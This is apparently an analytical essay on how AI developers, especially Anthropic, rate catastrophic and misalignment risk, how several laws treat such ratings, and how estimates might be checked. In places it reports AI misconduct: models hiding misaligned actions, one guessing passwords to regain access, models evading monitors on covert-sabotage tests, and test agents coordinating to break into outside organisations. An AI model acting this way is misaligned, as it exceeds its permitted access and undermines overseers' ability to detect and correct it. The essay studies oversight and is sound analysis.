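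The top level has no upper limit, so even a clear catastrophe would test only the panel's probabilities. The panel gave every area more than a 1% chance of reaching that level, so each area's five-year 99% ES falls within it. If the harm were deaths, the ES could be anything from just over 1 million to 8 billion.

Saeri and colleagues rank the areas by average severity on the scale from 1 to 5, but this average does not measure expected loss. An expert who is certain of a level 3 harm, which covers financial losses of $1 million to $100 million, has an average of 3. An expert who gives equal chances to levels 1 and 5 has the same average. The first expert's expected loss is at most $100 million, while the second's is at least $50 billion.

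## AI developers' published risk ratings and the laws that require them

The experts in the previous section gave probabilities and dollar amounts. The companies that build the most capable AI systems also estimate catastrophic risk, but they mostly publish the result as a word. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, issues a document called a system card with each new model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, rates the risk from misalignment "very low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, rates it "low".

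A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developer and users did not intend. Anthropic worries that a misaligned model with access to sensitive systems could, for example, tamper with safety research and so make a later global catastrophe more likely. No such catastrophe occurred between July and September, so the change of rating was not a response to one.

### From "very low" to "low"

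Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) gave the first rating of this kind in a trial report on Anthropic's models. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an independent review by the evaluation group METR.

| Date | Models | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
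| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 and other current models | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 and other current models | Low |

The label stayed the same for nine months although Anthropic acknowledged that the risk had risen. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview explains part of the rise. Anthropic had seen the model take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and in rare cases earlier versions had hidden what they did.

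Anthropic based its July rating on the argument that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose risk it had already rated very low, and behaved no worse. On SHADE-Arena and LinuxArena, which test whether a model can complete a hidden harmful task without a monitor noticing, Opus 5 succeeded more often than some recent models but less often than Mythos Preview. When Anthropic monitored its own use of Opus 5, it found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. In one case an early version lost its login to a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic judged that such actions served the user's task and did not indicate significant risk.

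Comparisons like this carry over the earlier model's rating, including any error in it. They can also hide a gradual rise in risk. If ten successive models were each 10% riskier than the last, the risk would rise by a factor of 2.6, though no single step might seem large enough to change the label.

The September rating refers to a longer argument in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which numbers its claims so that later system cards can update them. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose without leaving evidence. Several other claims depend on this one, because Anthropic treats not having seen serious sabotage as evidence that there is none.

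Mythos 5.1 was the first model to do better than Mythos Preview on tests of this ability. On LinuxArena, it evaded the monitor 22% of the time when it did not reason at length before acting, and 13.9% of the time when it did. Mythos Preview evaded an older, weaker monitor 15% of the time in both settings. Anthropic concluded that the new results did not significantly weaken Claim 1, because the company now uses a stronger monitor. That may be right, but the card does not give an evasion rate at which the claim would fail.

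Anthropic had already raised the rating in August, so Mythos 5.1 was not the cause. It cited greater uncertainty after disclosures about how AI models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, though it believed its arguments "likely still supported" a lower rating. The August report covers the company's models as of 15 July, nine days before the Opus 5 card rated the risk very low. Between the card and the report, Anthropic lost some confidence in its reasoning about largely the same models.

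Raising an estimate for that reason can be correct. Suppose a company thinks the risk is 1 in 100,000 if its argument is sound and 1% if the argument has a serious flaw. The overall risk is then about 1 in 9,000 if the chance of a flaw is 1%, and about 1 in 1,000 if it is 10%. Almost all of the estimate depends on the chance of a flaw, which nobody can calculate from the argument itself.

The two ratings may also describe different events. The July rating applied to "significantly harmful outcomes" that misaligned actions substantially enable, and the September rating applied to "catastrophic harm" from misalignment. If every catastrophe is a significantly harmful outcome, Anthropic gave the narrower event the higher risk rating.

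Critics have also disputed the reasoning behind other ratings. In July, Anthropic decided that Opus 5 could not replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons. Part of the evidence was a harmless test that gave a model 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, while one run of Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs and another produced none and was idle for its last eight hours. thezvi objected in *Claude Opus 5* that no competent user would let a model idle for eight hours without stepping in, and that the relevant question is what such a user could get out of it. The test also had only three runs.

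### Words in place of probability and severity

Neither card's section on alignment risk gives a probability, a death toll or an amount of money. The August report outlines a calculation that divides the harm from naturally arising misalignment into three parts: problems Anthropic already knows about, unknown problems that affect a model's behaviour generally, and unknown problems that appear only in particular situations. Each part is the product of how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how likely the safeguards are to fail. Anthropic then argues for a label such as "low" for most of these factors.

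For unknown problems that affect a model generally, Anthropic rates the likelihood "very low" and the chance that safeguards fail "somewhat low", but it does not seem to label the harm. Two readers could agree with everything Anthropic wrote and still reach very different estimates. If one takes the labels to mean 0.1% and 10% and imagines 1 million deaths, the probability is 1 in 10,000, and the formula from the first section gives a 99% expected shortfall (ES) of 10,000 deaths. If the other takes them to mean 1% and 30% and imagines 8 billion deaths, the probability is 3 in 1,000 and the ES is 2.4 billion deaths.

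The disagreement between these readers is hypothetical, but people do interpret such words differently. Richards Heuer, who worked for the US Central Intelligence Agency, asked 23 NATO officers what percentages they associated with such phrases, and their answers varied widely.

### What the laws require

Anthropic has legal reasons to publish its assessments. Its system cards refer to a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and for the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

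The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, the two inputs to an expected shortfall (ES). It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the voluntary Code of Practice sets out a way to comply. Developers who sign the code model how each risk could lead to harm, starting from written scenarios and using methods that are at least state of the art (Measure 3.3), and estimate the probability and severity of that harm (Measure 3.4).

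The estimate can be verbal or numerical. The Code's examples range from a single word, such as "moderate", to a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros. SaferAI's models of cyberattacks would suit the numerical format, and a rating of "low" resembles the single-word one. Developers send their reports to the European Commission's AI Office. The Code also calls for independent evaluators in many cases, but they test the model and do not have to recalculate the risk. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching its duties or supplying misleading information. An honest and careful estimate that later proves too low would not in itself be a breach.

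California's law took effect in January 2026 and requires no probability either. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The law does not quantify "material". How far an incident exceeds the threshold makes no difference, as in a count of value-at-risk (VaR) breaches.

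Large developers must publish a framework for managing such risks and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. They must disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but need not involve any. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time, so a wrong estimate is not in itself a violation.

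New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, after amendments that brought it close to the Californian law. Both laws require developers to publish a framework but not a probability. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the act, and developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but as in California, a poor risk estimate is not itself a violation.

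Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it described, whether the results support the published summary, and whether staff followed the company's own framework. A "low" risk rating can't be checked in the same way. If the developer has never attached a probability to the rating, the auditor has no figure to test, and even with a figure there would be no record of catastrophes to compare it with.

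Under bank regulation, unlike these rules, a supervisor who counts too many VaR breaches raises the bank's capital requirement without having to show that anyone lied or was careless. This works because the supervisor has 250 outcomes a year from which to detect an honest mistake.

### What incidents can test

Several AI incidents short of catastrophe have occurred in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency.

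Such incidents can test a forecast of how often they happen, if someone made one. Suppose one expert had said in January that there was a 1% chance that an AI system under test would break into an outside organisation that year, and another had said 50%. A single break-in would favour the second forecast by 50 to 1. A break-in could not test the rating "very low" in this way, because the rating concerned catastrophes and implied no particular number of smaller incidents.

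Incidents can also test assumptions inside an argument. Part of Anthropic's case for its safeguards is that a model that wanted to do harm would probably try several times, some attempts would happen where the company is watching, monitors would notice at least one, and staff would then stop the harm. The disclosures bear on the second and third of these steps. If nobody noticed the April break-in for weeks, that is evidence that tests were poorly monitored, though not necessarily that other uses were.

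The last step, from an incident to a catastrophe, is still nearly untested. Four break-ins, at Hugging Face and the three organisations Anthropic disclosed, led to no catastrophe. If they were independent and each had the same chance c of becoming one, they rule out only values of c above 53% at the 5% level. Ruling out values above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 such incidents without a catastrophe. If incidents are ten times as frequent as expected, the estimate of total risk should rise tenfold only if the estimate of c stays the same, and the incidents themselves may change that estimate.

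Incidents may raise or lower a risk estimate. METR concluded that the agents who attacked Hugging Face seemed mainly to want to understand how the test was scored. This could reassure a reader, because the agents were not trying to hurt anyone, or alarm one, because hundreds of agents coordinated a real attack for so small a purpose. Precursor analysis of reactor near misses is difficult for the same reason.

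Safeguards can also fail without causing any incident. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog rud.is, reports that Anthropic revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing that it had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in its classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests. Anthropic later judged the earlier rating too favourable, even though no known attack had revealed the gap and the record of outcomes was the same as it would have been with the classifiers in place.

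### The dispute over using the probabilities in policy

Governments could ask for probabilities if words are too vague, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept forecasts of extinction as an academic exercise and as a help to private decisions, but object to governments using them to restrict what people may do, for example by limiting the release of open AI models. They say a government owes the people it restricts a justification they could reasonably accept.

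They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. A forecaster can point to similar past events, but none are similar enough to extinction by AI. A forecaster can also derive the number from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly do when they use thousands of small asteroid impacts and the physics of dust to estimate how often a catastrophic one occurs. No such theory exists for technological progress and politics. Failing these, the forecaster can only offer a personal judgement and a good record on other questions.

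Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a forecasting record could help, because scoring rules barely penalize overestimating the probability of rare events. In their example, the true probabilities of many events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One forecaster always states the true probability, and another does the same except that they state 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the first forecaster is better under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

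Those figures are so large because the two forecasters answer different sets of questions, so luck in which events happen outweighs the difference in skill. In a tournament, everyone can answer the same questions. The two forecasters' penalties then differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and by the same approximate method, about 100,000 questions are enough under either score. Only about 1,000 of those questions concern these rare events. Detecting a forecaster who says 1% for events with a true probability of 1 in 1 million would take fewer, since about 300 such events without a single occurrence would be enough to reject the 1%.

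We can therefore detect overestimation when there are hundreds of comparable rare events. For extinction by AI, the argument has to rest on the other claim, that skill in forecasting other rare events would be little evidence of skill in forecasting this one.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the logarithmic score pushes forecasters towards high estimates, because its penalty for a wrong forecast of zero is infinite. A forecaster torn equally between 1% and 1 in 1 million does best by reporting about 0.5%, the mean of the two. On a logarithmic scale, that is much closer to 1%, and they suggest that the median might better match what people mean by a true belief. The mean is still the right number for a loss calculation, because expected deaths are proportional to the average probability, and so is the 99% ES as long as the total probability stays below 1%.

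Forecasters reply that policymakers have to make judgements about the future, and that refusing to state numbers only hides those judgements. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a claim about probabilities. Forecasters add that a range of opinion is useful information, that changes in a group's forecast show how the group is responding to new evidence, and that people who state a number open themselves to correction.

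One reply illustrates the last point with an example that contains an unintended error. Its imagined sceptic puts the risk at 1 in 1 million, thinks there is a 1% chance of an AI-enabled attack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the estimate to 1 in 1,000 if that happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching 1 in 1,000 implies a risk of at least 1 in 100,000 today, ten times the sceptic's figure. The error would have been undetectable if the sceptic had said only, "I think it's very unlikely, but I'd be more worried after a big attack."

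The same reply cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a forecasting success. Metaculus opened a question on an invasion in December 2021, and its combined forecast rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers contradicted each other. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example shows that a group can keep a useful running estimate of an unusual event. But the question resolved within 11 weeks, and forecasters had troop movements to follow. A long-run forecast of extinction has no similar resolution to show people whether a rise was justified.

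People can interpret even a numerical risk estimate differently. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before calling themselves optimists.

Both sides could accept policies whose value does not depend on the exact probability. Suppose a measure would cut the chance of 8 billion deaths by a tenth, and a government values each life at $10 million.

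| Chance of 8 billion deaths without the measure | Expected lives saved | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8 million | $80 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80,000 | $800 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | 800 | $8 billion |

A measure costing $5 billion passes in every row, and one costing $1 trillion passes only in the first. Narayanan and Kapoor set a stricter test by recommending policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The $5 billion measure would fail if the risk were 1 in 10 million. A reader of their essay asked why governments shouldn't also require that a policy be good if the risk is high. The table assumes that the measure cuts the risk by a tenth, which is as hard to check as the risk itself.

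Narayanan and Kapoor see a role for forecasts of AI milestones, such as economic effects or performance on realistic tasks, because milestones occur often enough for a forecaster to build a track record. But they caution that precise questions about milestones tend to be narrow, such as whether an AI will pass a certain exam.

### Holding the estimator to account

If a tail estimate cannot be checked against outcomes, other people have to check it. The least demanding way is to make estimators write down their assumptions. Anthropic does this with its numbered claims, which let an outsider notice the 22% on LinuxArena and ask why it did not overturn Claim 1. But a recorded assumption that fails has no set consequence. The author decides whether the change is significant, and some of the evidence is secret. The public version of the August report, for example, omits many of Anthropic's main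 measures of how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

Indicators fixed in advance go further, because the developer says what observation would change its view. Anthropic uses CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the causes of problems that the company's engineers once solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an unreleased model scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. If a model passes 85%, readers will know that Anthropic can no longer cite this test as evidence that the model could not fully replace its research staff.

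A developer that sets its own risk indicators can also retire them. Anthropic used to rely on a set of research tasks to rule out dangerous ability in AI research. By July 2026, Opus 5 had passed the top human threshold on all but two, and in September the company did not run the tasks. Its explanation is plausible, since a model can pass these tasks and still be a poor substitute for a researcher. But the company then treated its models' success as a reason to doubt the tasks rather than the low risk rating.

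Definitions can also change. One of Anthropic's tests measures whether a model can design fragments of viral DNA that get past screening by companies that make DNA to order. In the July card, the threshold for high concern was evading every screening method for at least one of ten viruses or other pathogens. In the September card, it was meeting every criterion for all ten on every method. The change did not affect safeguards, because Anthropic already assumes its best models can help with known weapons. Anthropic also plans to drop the test. But an outsider relying on the indicator would have been following a different one by September. A regulator could prevent this by controlling the thresholds itself, but it would then keep some that research has shown to be poor.

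Independent re-estimation addresses developers' conflict of interest. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the claim in Anthropic's February 2026 report that catastrophic risk from AI that automates research was very low. METR, which had access to unpublished material, concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim, citing problems with its analytical rigour. Anthropic's September card rates this category of risk low.

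A reviewer has no more outcomes to examine than the developer does, and often depends on the developer for information. In its review of Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's benchmark scores, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. METR said it was not verifying whether the model met any particular threshold, and its review covered AI research ability, not misalignment.

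Reviewers can disagree by a factor of 100 or more, as participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did. If a developer estimates a risk of 1 in 10,000 and a reviewer estimates 1 in 100, the average is about 1 in 200, and almost all of it comes from the reviewer's estimate. The choice of reviewer would then largely determine the result, and a developer free to choose would have a reason to pick one who gives low estimates.

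Liability and insurance would give developers and insurers a financial stake in the risk estimate. An insurer that covers a developer for damage has to set a price every year, and it loses money if the price is too low. For harms like fraud and data theft, claims would soon show whether the insurer had estimated their frequency correctly. But developers and insurers can't pay more than they have. If a developer with $1 trillion in assets owes $10 million for each death, it can pay for 100,000 deaths, and any further deaths cost it nothing.

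In the four-branch example of the first section, half of the worst 1% of outcomes involve at least 1 million deaths and the other half involve 1,000. Counting only the deaths the developer can pay for, the 99% ES is

(0.005 × 100,000 + 0.005 × 1,000) / 0.01 = 50,500 deaths,

or $505 billion. Moving the probability of 8 billion deaths to the 1 million branch leaves this figure unchanged, although it greatly lowers the full ES. The developer therefore has no financial reason to find out which distribution is right, and neither does an insurer whose cover ends at the same point.

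The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that a court can still compensate, the court should add punitive damages for the uninsurable catastrophe that the developer's conduct risked. Developers would then pay for extreme tail risk while they and their victims are still alive. To set the amount, however, the court would need to know how likely the incident was to become a catastrophe and how many people would have died.
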